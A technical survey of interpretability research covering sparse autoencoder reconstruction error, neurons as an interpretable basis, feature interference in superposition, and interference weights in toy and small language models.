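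To separate learned from inherited structure, the study measured how widely each dictionary direction's activity was spread across different tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads. In the random networks, most directions responded to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represented more abstract properties. But the control, which had no meaningful input, had a high spread at every layer, so the measure is useful only alongside evidence that the directions are meaningful.

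Other comparisons have favoured trained networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones, and in which interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones. In their own results, the gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models than for large ones. They conclude that average scores can't establish that dictionaries have found what a network has learned, but they don't conclude that dictionaries miss it.

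Korznikov and colleagues also call their paper a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders. Defenders of autoencoders had conceded part of the problem two years earlier. Bushnaq (2024) complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that autoencoders reproduced activations badly. A researcher posting as leogao largely agreed, but proposed also judging autoencoders by whether people could give necessary and sufficient explanations of when each direction is active. Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 study of modular addition, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate these dictionaries, and guessed that they could be useful despite their errors.

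Leogao's standard is stricter than the automated tests, which only require a description to separate 50 activating passages from 50 random ones, so the random baselines don't refute it. Nanda instead defends sparse dictionaries as useful tools, which they could be without finding the structured part. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards practical aims too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now puts more effort into near-term safety work than into decomposing whole networks.

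### Neurons as the structured class

A learned dictionary fails the condition that the class be fixed in advance. Neurons meet it, because the architecture determines the list of neurons before training begins. In the blocks that contain most of a language model's neurons, each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. The output of such a block is therefore a sum of known directions with no remainder, but researchers doubted that the individual terms meant anything.

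*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many responses that seem unrelated developed from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, a famous neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

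The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it, as Cammarata acknowledges. If a researcher can always find a story connecting two responses, "one job" excludes very little, much as unrestricted nilsequences did. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton could be right even if every neuron had one job, because labeling a neuron does not explain how the network combines it with the others.

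Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later made the claim testable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, they deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in most of a newer Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to describe individual neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but Heap and colleagues showed that random networks can also do well on tests of this kind. A better test was to delete a neuron and put back activity simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

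Sparsity looks less impressive when we compare models of different sizes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The structure theorems limit the number of pieces however large the object is. These neuron counts show no sign of such a limit, although larger models also do more and may need more pieces.

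*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, looks at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix two subjects if judged by its inputs, but its effect is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

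Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons also give descriptions of a language model's computation as sparse as those from autoencoders. The comparison may differ between kinds of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

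Superposition may also differ between parts of the same network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where many features must share limited space, but not among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Korznikov and Heap tested dictionaries for the residual stream, and these could still be needed if the neurons had no superposition. A neuron can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways this can happen, such as when features are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

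Both sides of this dispute assume that directions are the right units for describing activations. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. If this happened in ordinary computation, a list of directions and coefficients would not be enough to determine what an activation represents. However, Hewitt trained these vectors to have such effects, and they may push a model into states that normal text never produces.

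## Whether what a dictionary leaves out is noise

A sparse autoencoder's error counts as noise only if it passes a test for pseudorandomness and removing it leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged. Researchers have run both kinds of test since 2024, and an error can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error a simple formula could predict. They used open language models from Google and Meta. For each dictionary, they fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the autoencoder's error from the activation, then tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted about half of the error. A second linear formula predicted only the error's squared length and captured more than 90% of its variation.

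We would expect the second result if the error consisted of missed features. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features with perpendicular directions, one with strength 3 whenever it is present and the other with strength 2. The squared length of the error is 9 when only the first is present, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A linear formula can reproduce these values from the activation by adding 9 when the first feature is present and 4 when the second is.

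Depending on the dictionary, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, and the formula for squared length captured between 70% and 95%. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) adds that the score for the error is an average over coordinates that vary by different amounts, so it isn't necessarily a share of the total error.

A dictionary's error can be predictable from the activation and still be noise. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, one that carries a feature and one that carries random numbers, and the dictionary describes only the first. The error is then the second coordinate, which a linear map can predict perfectly from the activation. So the result of Engels and colleagues shows that dictionaries systematically leave out certain directions, but not that those directions contain features.

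To look for features, they split one dictionary's error into the part their map predicted and the part it didn't, which were about equal in size, and trained a new dictionary on each. The new dictionaries left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the unpredictable part. The directions learned from the unpredictable part were also slightly harder to describe in words. This is some evidence that the unpredictable part contains fewer missed features, though the gap is small.

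They then added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the network, and each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. The half of the error that looked more like noise therefore affected the loss about as much as the half that looked like missed structure.

Larger dictionaries help only up to a point. At a fixed sparsity in the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted formula for the unexplained share of the variance was

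0.186 + 2.708 × (number of directions)^(−0.317).

This gives 31% for 16,384 directions and 22% for about a million, with a floor of 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues measured, so it isn't a proven minimum. They also replaced the encoder with a greedy search, to check whether the autoencoder was choosing its directions poorly. The search reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

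### Comparing the error with random changes

Another test of the error is whether it does more damage than a random change of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that it did, and called the errors pathological. Two follow-up studies then found that the gap disappeared if the random change pointed along the difference between two randomly chosen activations.

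The choice of baseline matters because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random change drawn evenly from all directions lies mostly in directions where real activations hardly vary, and the network may barely use those directions. An autoencoder's error lies in directions where activations do vary, so a fair comparison needs random changes in those directions too.

In one of the follow-ups, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors to a range of lengths and measured how much the network's output probabilities changed. For ordinary dictionaries, the results were close to those for random changes matched to the variation of real activations. Short changes had little effect, and beyond a certain length the effect grew steadily. By this test the errors look random, which means they are about as harmful as typical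 random changes of the same length. They are negligible only if they are short enough to fall within the initial range where changes have little effect.

Unlike dictionaries trained to preserve the network's activations, those trained to preserve its output made errors that had little effect up to a length of about 50 and a sharply larger effect beyond it. Training had apparently moved the error into directions where moderate errors barely change the output.

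A related experiment in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gave a more reassuring result. Giglemiani and colleagues moved one activation step by step towards another and recorded where the output changed most sharply. When they moved it towards the autoencoder's reconstruction of the second activation instead, the sharp change came only slightly later. The reconstruction had lost only a little of the information that the network responds to.

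### Which features an optimal dictionary can leave out

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that even a perfectly trained dictionary can leave features in its error, and derives a condition that any such feature must satisfy.

The analysis assumes the best possible encoder, with coefficients that cannot be negative, directions of length 1, and a penalty of 2λ times the sum of the coefficients. Take a feature that the dictionary lacks and that is uncorrelated with the rest of the error. Let s be its strength minus its average strength, let σ² be its variance, and let c be the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some dictionary element. For the feature to stay in the error, every element must satisfy

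λ × (smallest s)/σ² ≤ −c ≤ λ × (largest s)/σ²,

where the smallest and largest values are taken over inputs on which that element is inactive.

The left-hand inequality comes from adding a small multiple of s to the element's coefficient. This improves the reconstruction if the two directions overlap. But s is sometimes negative, and the coefficient can't go below zero where the element was inactive, so the whole coefficient must shift upwards, which increases the sparsity penalty. The inequality holds if this increase is at least as large as the improvement in reconstruction. The right-hand inequality comes from subtracting a multiple of s instead.

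For example, let λ = 0.05 and suppose the missing feature has strength 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Then s is 0.9 or −0.1, and σ² = 0.09. If both values occur while the element is inactive, the feature can stay in the error as long as c is between −0.5 and 0.056. This condition is easy to satisfy in a space of thousands of dimensions, because unrelated directions there are usually almost perpendicular.

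Suppose the element represents "dog" and the missing feature is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is absent, so s is always −0.1 and the only permitted value of c is 0.056. Even a perpendicular "labrador" direction fails the test. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" element must include the "labrador" direction in that element. A looser relationship restricts the direction less. If "yellow" is strong in daytime and weak at night, it can stay in the error unless its direction points away from that of "daytime".

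So the features that can safely stay in the error are those that vary freely while the dictionary's elements are inactive. Noise would vary in the same way, so an error unrelated to the dictionary's activity could be either noise or a feature independent of the ones already found.

Dorrell also proves that adding an element can't improve an optimal dictionary if no activation has an error longer than λ. An error that short has an inner product of at most λ with every direction of length 1, which is a pseudorandomness guarantee much like the one from the greedy loop. But making every error that short may require a very large dictionary. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one element for every activation, so the structured class includes everything.

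These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal dictionary learning rather than any particular autoencoder. They also depend on the data. Dorrell tested GPT-2 dictionaries trained on web text and found the clearest violations on computer code. The dictionary elements involved responded to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level details in web text. An error that an optimal dictionary would leave uncorrected on one kind of text may contain useful structure on another.

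### An error that is perpendicular to the gradient

We can compare the error with the gradient instead of with dictionary directions. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the log-probability of the next token fastest. To a first approximation, an error perpendicular to the gradient should have no effect on the prediction.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) reports such an error in a small Llama model. For each token, the method picks the layer, out of nine, whose activation seems to matter most to the prediction. It trains a single autoencoder on all the picked activations. The average cosine similarity between the autoencoder's error and the gradient was 0.010 in magnitude, compared with 0.018 for random directions and 0.033 for the original activations.

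Replacing the activations with reconstructions made of 64 directions reduced the loss by 0.20. An ordinary autoencoder with the same number of active directions increased it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues then split the error into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient. Adding the parallel part back to the reconstruction reduced the loss by a further 0.11, but adding the perpendicular part back raised it by 0.33. They conclude that the autoencoder improved the prediction by removing the perpendicular part.

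The method uses the next token to choose a layer, which might have leaked the answer. But the loss fell by almost the same amount when the network's top prediction replaced the true next token.

The experiment also shows that an error can pass this test without being negligible. A rise of 0.33 in the loss divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.4. The gradient gives only the effect of very small changes, and this error isn't small. For example, the gradient of the function a + b² at a = b = 0 points entirely along a, so the first-order test predicts that changing b will have no effect. But moving b from 0 to 2 raises the function by 4.

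The replacement also changed the network's output a lot. Zeng and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which compares all the output probabilities before and after the replacement. It was 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the ordinary autoencoder. When they retrained the dictionary's directions to match the original output, the divergence fell to 98, but the improvement disappeared and the loss was 0.07 above the original. They interpret the high divergence as a sign of sharper prediction. That may be right, but if the aim is to explain what the network does, a reconstruction that predicts text better than the network is still inaccurate.

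### Less variance explained, more behaviour preserved

Much of the activation at a later layer is carried over from earlier ones, so ordinary dictionaries at different layers learn the same information repeatedly. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, May 2026) first predicts the later activation from an earlier one with a linear map and a constant, then trains a dictionary on whatever the prediction misses. The full reconstruction is the sum of the prediction and the dictionary's output.

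In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, these residualised dictionaries explained 78–86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 82–90% for ordinary dictionaries. Despite this larger error, the residualised dictionaries preserved the network's predictions better at every level of sparsity when the team replaced the activations at four layers and gave each dictionary clean inputs.

Ordinary dictionaries, however, did better at the sparsest settings when the replacements ran one after another in Pythia, so that later dictionaries received activations that earlier replacements had altered. They also usually did better in a test of removing a misleading attribute while keeping the information needed for a task.

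Shi and colleagues report a more extreme mismatch between variance and behaviour in proprietary models. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They then approximated the vector that represents a concept with the best 16 of these directions. The approximation captured only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When they swapped this component for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest of the vector instead, the second concept appeared there in only 5%.

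The rest of the vector accounts for nearly all the variance but is almost negligible for this one task. Shi and colleagues know of no replication. The experiment doesn't show which of the two components an autoencoder would recover, but it does show why a dictionary trained to minimise squared error may use its capacity poorly. They cite a clear case in which the highest-variance direction at one point in a network had no measurable function after the first position in the text. An ordinary dictionary used 593 elements for that direction, while one trained to preserve the output used two.

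### Three quantities called "dark matter"

Researchers often call what their dictionaries don't explain "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues point out that published figures for dark matter measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | At most 35% unexplained |
| Influence travelling from input to output | An 18-layer language model | 39% passes through errors |
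| Prompts whose explanation satisfied the researchers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter of those tried |

We can't convert one of these into another. The second comes from graphs in which features influence later features and "error nodes" stand for whatever the dictionaries missed. It depends heavily on path length, because each step is another chance to pass through an error node.

In the 18-layer model, for example, 37% of the influence avoided every error node when each layer had its own dictionary, compared with 61% when the layers shared one. The score for single connections rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, but the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If we treat each score as the chance that one step avoids an error node, we get 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the reported figures. So most of the improvement probably came from shorter paths, not from smaller errors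 at each step.

These graphs reproduce the network's output exactly on the prompt they describe because they include the error nodes, so the match is not evidence that the nodes are noise. In a separate study that Shi and colleagues cite, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit the researchers had found.

### Why a small change in average loss is not enough

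The usual evidence that an error is harmless is that the average loss hardly changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This evidence is much weaker than a proof that the error is negligible, like the proofs for arithmetic progressions.

Even the size of the change in loss can mislead, because many researchers report it as the share of the loss "recovered", where 0% means deleting the activation and 100% means leaving it alone. Deletion raises the loss so much that high scores are easy to get. Judging by figures from Zeng and colleagues, it adds between 6 and 8 to the loss in their model. A reconstruction that added 0.7 would still score about 90%, even though it would halve the typical probability of the correct token.

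The average loss can rise by 0.01 because every token has become slightly harder to predict, or because the loss on one token in every 1,000 has risen by 10 while the rest are unaffected. A rise of 10 divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000. Engels and colleagues found that errors are spread unevenly, and that small and large dictionaries reconstruct largely the same contexts badly. A bigger dictionary may therefore improve the average without fixing the worst cases.

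The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose a model gives that token a probability of 0.6, and the reconstruction moves the other 0.4 from a polite alternative to an abusive one. The loss stays the same, though a user who samples from the model will see a difference. The KL divergence would change, but researchers usually average it over inputs too.

Researchers often replace one layer at a time, but a full account of a network requires replacing many. Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B. When each residualised dictionary received clean activations, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06. When the replacements ran in sequence, so that each one's input carried the effects of earlier errors, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of two to three. Ordinary dictionaries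 did worse, with rises of 1.59 to 2.37.

We also can't find the total damage by adding up the damage from each layer. In Pythia, replacing four layers together with ordinary dictionaries had a far smaller effect than the sum of the effects of replacing each one alone, especially at the sparsest settings. Unlike the sum of errors for progressions, the sum of single-layer effects doesn't guarantee anything about the joint effect, and here it was a poor estimate.

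### A proposal to bound the influence of discarded detail

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for something closer to a result showing that the omitted detail is negligible. The proposal is inspired by renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to average out fine detail while preserving a system's large-scale behaviour. Physicists can often predict how a material behaves without tracking every atom, and in some cases can prove that the missing detail has almost no effect.

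A researcher would choose an observable, such as task performance or a measure of dangerous behaviour, and an acceptable error ε. A method would then sort the network's features by how much they affect the observable, keep the relevant ones, and bound the influence of the rest. The strong form of this bound would guarantee that no change confined to the discarded features, even a rare and potentially catastrophic one, could move the observable by more than ε.

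This addresses several weaknesses of the average-loss test. It specifies the quantity of interest, covers rare changes, and requires the bound to hold as the description becomes coarser.

Greenspan and colleagues propose a research agenda rather than prove a theorem. Physicists usually know what "fine" and "coarse" mean, because distance or energy provides a natural scale. Networks have many candidate scales, including passage length and the variance in a direction, and a poor choice could discard what matters. The examples above suggest that ranking by variance alone is risky. Physical interactions are also mostly local, which limits how far a small disturbance can spread, and it isn't clear what would limit the spread in a network. If each of 20 layers could multiply an error by up to 1.5, the worst-case bound would allow it to grow more than 3,000-fold.

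The team therefore thinks a weaker, probabilistic bound is more achievable, and expects rigorous results first in toy models under restricted conditions. In larger models, researchers could at least perturb the directions that a description treats as irrelevant and measure how far the observable moves. A large movement would refute a claimed bound, but small movements would not prove it, because random perturbations are unlikely to include the rare change that the bound is meant to cover.

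## Interference between features in superposition

Even if a dictionary reconstructed each activation exactly as a sum of features, the features would still interfere with each other because their directions overlap. In simple cases this interference behaves like random noise, and we can calculate how much of it a network can tolerate. The calculation fails when features tend to occur together, or when someone chooses the input to make it fail.

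### How much noise other features add

Let N features have directions w₁, …, w_N of length 1 in a space of d dimensions, and let fⱼ be the strength of feature j. The activation h is the sum of all the fⱼwⱼ. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with its direction:

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is the interference.

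Suppose that k other features are active at strength 1 and that all the directions are random. An overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages 0. Its average square is 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and each has the same average. The interference is the sum of k independent overlaps, so its variance is k/d and its standard deviation is √(k/d). In a high-dimensional space, it is close to Gaussian.

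In 1,000 dimensions, interference from ten other active features has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, an absent feature is falsely detected only if interference exceeds five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The table shows what happens with 100,000 features as more become active.

| Other active features | Standard deviation | Chance of a false reading, per absent feature | Expected false readings per input |
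|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0000003 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.0002 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 600 |

Interference depends far more on the number of active features than on the total number. With ten of a million features active, we would still expect only 0.3 false readings. So superposition lets a network store many features with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

The middle row shows how an average can mislead. With 20 active features, 99.98% of the readings are right, but every input still has about as many false features as true ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives an extreme theoretical example of a layer that has an expected error rate below 10⁻²¹ and still fails on most inputs. A layer with more outputs is more likely to get at least one of them wrong, even when the average error per output stays the same.

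Choosing directions carefully can't make the total overlap much smaller than it is for random directions. For N features in d dimensions, the matrix of all the inner products has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to N, so the squares of its entries must add up to at least N²/d. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least N(N − d)/d, a bound that Shi and colleagues review. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap must be at least 0.00099, compared with 0.001 for random directions. Training can still determine which pairs of features overlap, and this is important.

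### Why thresholds matter

If ten of the 100,000 features in this example are active on each input, the raw readings have an average squared error of 0.01. That is a hundred times the error from answering 0 for every feature, which is 0.0001. Applying the threshold, which sets readings below 0.5 to 0 and the rest to 1, reduces the error of the readings to about 0.0000003.

No purely linear method can do this. A lower bound from Shi and colleagues implies that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, even the best linear readout would lose 99% of the variance in this example.

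The standard demonstration of superposition is a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. It compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list Wx and tries to recover the original with

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a list of constants, usually negative. In the trained models, some features had a dimension to themselves, some shared dimensions, and the model dropped others altogether.

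When two features are rarely active, a model with only one dimension for them makes fewer errors by sharing it than by dropping a feature. The model can represent one feature with positive numbers and the other with negative numbers. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, sharing fails only when both are active, which happens on one input in 10,000. Dropping a feature would cause an error on one input in 100.

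A network with many layers also has to stop errors from building up. If each of 25 layers added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total would have a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the threshold. A ReLU with a negative constant removes small interference from absent features, but it also shrinks the active ones and passes on their noise. Two ReLUs can clean up both. For a reading r, the function

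10 × ReLU(r − 0.45) − 10 × ReLU(r − 0.55)

equals 0 whenever r is below 0.45 and 1 whenever r is above 0.55. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly every reading falls in one of these two ranges and comes out exactly right.

This would take two neurons for every feature, and a layer in superposition has far fewer neurons than that. Theorists have therefore designed networks in which features share the neurons that do the cleaning. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) alternates layers that compute with layers that correct errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) restates its guarantees. If we ignore logarithmic factors and assume that few features are active, a computing layer produces errors of about 1/√d, and a correction layer can handle errors of up to about d^(1/4)/√N. The two fit together as long as

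1/√d ≤ d^(1/4)/√N, or equivalently N ≤ d^(3/2).

For d = 1,000, that would allow about 32,000 features, though the logarithmic factors could change this a lot. After correction, the remaining error is again about √(k/d), where k now counts all the active features. Correction keeps the error from growing with depth but can't eliminate it, because the features still share the same space.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses a different design for features that are either on or off, in which thresholds restore exact zeros and ones after every stage. In the proof, the connections are chosen independently at random, and with high probability all the noise is small enough for the thresholds to remove.

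These designs show that networks could compute reliably in superposition, but they don't show that trained networks do. Linsefors thinks the drawbacks of error correction among a transformer's neurons would probably outweigh the benefits. She also points to an analysis of a language model's weights that found fewer active components than neurons in the neuron layers. One would expect the opposite if many features shared each neuron.

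### When interference stops looking random

With few dimensions, training often arranges feature directions in regular shapes rather than randomly. For example, five features in a plane can form a regular pentagon, in which each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

Suppose the constant in the toy model is −0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, it reads 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, its two neighbours read 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to 0. Only the active feature has a positive output. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into 0, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The only positive output is then for a feature that isn't active. If all five features are equally active,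 their directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as when none are active, so no threshold or other decoder can distinguish the two cases from the activation.

Whether these failures matter depends on which features occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure that takes this into account. For features that are either on or off, it equals the cosine similarity of their directions multiplied by the probability that both are on. Two directions with a similarity of 0.5 that are both active on one input in 10,000 score 0.00005. Two directions with a similarity of only 0.05 that are both active on one input in 100 score ten times as much. If two features never occur together, the score is zero whatever the angle between them. (An active feature can still cause a false reading of an absent one, which this measure doesn't count.)

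Interference can also build up when features that occur together have overlaps of the same sign with another feature. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap between two features is about 0.03 in magnitude. Forty active features whose overlaps have random signs contribute about √40 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2 to the reading of another feature. If all 40 overlaps are positive, they contribute 40 × 0.03 = 1.2, which is more than the feature itself would contribute if it were active. The formula √(k/d) assumes that groups with all-positive overlaps are no more likely to be active together than any other 40 features.

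Training can make use of interference between correlated features. For example, suppose two features are always equally active and have to share one dimension. The model can give each a weight of 1/√2, so the reading of the first feature is ½f₁ + ½f₂. The second term is interference, but because f₂ = f₁, the reading equals f₁. Removing the interference would leave only ½f₁, half the correct value.

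In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect with real correlations. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, then trained the toy model to compress these lists. The word "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas" because their directions overlapped and the words often occurred together. The directions for the months formed a circle. If every month appeared in a passage, their contributions to "Christmas" cancelled, which makes sense because a list of all twelve months is poor evidence for Christmas.

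In a simpler experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, Prieto and colleagues found that a model's use of interference depended on how many dimensions it had. Models with fewer than six reproduced the cycle and used the overlaps. Models with six to ten arranged the features in opposite pairs and relied on ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, the features did not need to share dimensions. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, also encouraged useful overlaps because solutions that use them need smaller weights. The same network can therefore contain both interference that it needs and interference that it has to filter out.

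Interference comes from the overlaps between feature directions. The activation consists entirely of features, so it has no separate interference vector that we could subtract, as we can subtract the pseudorandom part in the decompositions from combinatorics. We can only remove interference by changing the directions or by reading them differently, so the four conditions for ignoring a remainder don't apply to it directly.

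### Interference weights in a toy model

Interference also affects the connections between features. Suppose one layer writes feature i along the direction wᵢ and a later layer reads feature j along the direction vⱼ. The virtual weight between them is ⟨vⱼ, wᵢ⟩. Two directions in a crowded space are almost never exactly perpendicular, so nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the connection does anything useful. Two layers with dictionaries of ten million features each would have 10¹⁴ virtual weights between them.

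In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpreted the 2022 toy model to study these unwanted connections, which they call interference weights. Since the model is trained to reproduce its input, we can treat it as a simple circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. The ideal matrix of virtual weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The actual matrix is WᵀW, whose off-diagonal entries include 0.31 and −0.81 when five features form a pentagon.

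Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference weights, which can give different answers:

- We can compare each virtual weight with the one an uncompressed network would have. The difference is interference.
- We can delete a virtual weight and measure the loss. If the loss doesn't rise, the weight is interference.

For example, suppose a weight should be 1 but compression has reduced it to 0.9. The first definition treats interference as noise added to every weight, so this weight contains −0.1 of interference. The second sorts whole weights into useful and useless ones. Deleting this weight would raise the loss, so it is useful and doesn't count as interference.

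Even treating a weight as an ideal weight plus noise may be too simple. Olah and colleagues give the example of a circuit that has to double two features. If the features share one dimension, as positive and negative numbers, a single weight of 2 can double both, and that weight isn't the sum of the two original weights. When features overlap in more complicated ways, their circuits may share weights only partly.

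To test whether interference weights are random, the team trained two copies of a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using a different random seed for each to set the starting weights and the order of the data. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies. The interference weights in one copy gave no information about those in the other, so in this respect they were random. With longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly between the copies. The interference weights became more structured within each copy but still didn't match.

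In that model the useful weights were larger, so the two kinds of weight would have been easy to separate by size. This seems harder in real networks. Olah and colleagues built a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit, in which the two kinds overlapped in size. They had previously seen the same overlap in a small language model, for a feature that detects base64, a way of encoding data as text.

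Comparing seeds is less reliable when the inputs are correlated. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the geometry of ten independently trained networks, each fitting 90 classes into 30 dimensions. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the pattern of angles between classes had an average correlation of 0.17 between networks. The average rose to 0.80 when the inputs were correlated across all the classes. So if the data determine which features overlap, the same interference can recur in every network, and a researcher comparing seeds might mistake it for a useful connection.

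Correlations can also make some of the largest weights the least useful. Olah and colleagues trained a model on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. Training did little to keep these weights small, because the training data contained no cases where they mattered.

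### 331 million virtual weights in a trained model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The transformer has 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions.

The team expanded the model into virtual weights between its tokens, text positions, features and outputs. To get features, they replaced the block of neurons with a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the block's output from its input, and carried the prediction error along separately. The expanded version gives exactly the same outputs as the original but has about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times as many.

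For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make the prediction worse. It has little influence because other paths through the model make "utions" less likely.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that runs to an output, it is

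½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. This formula estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight.

A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is never plausible. For instance, with a source of strength 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, about 18,000 times as much.

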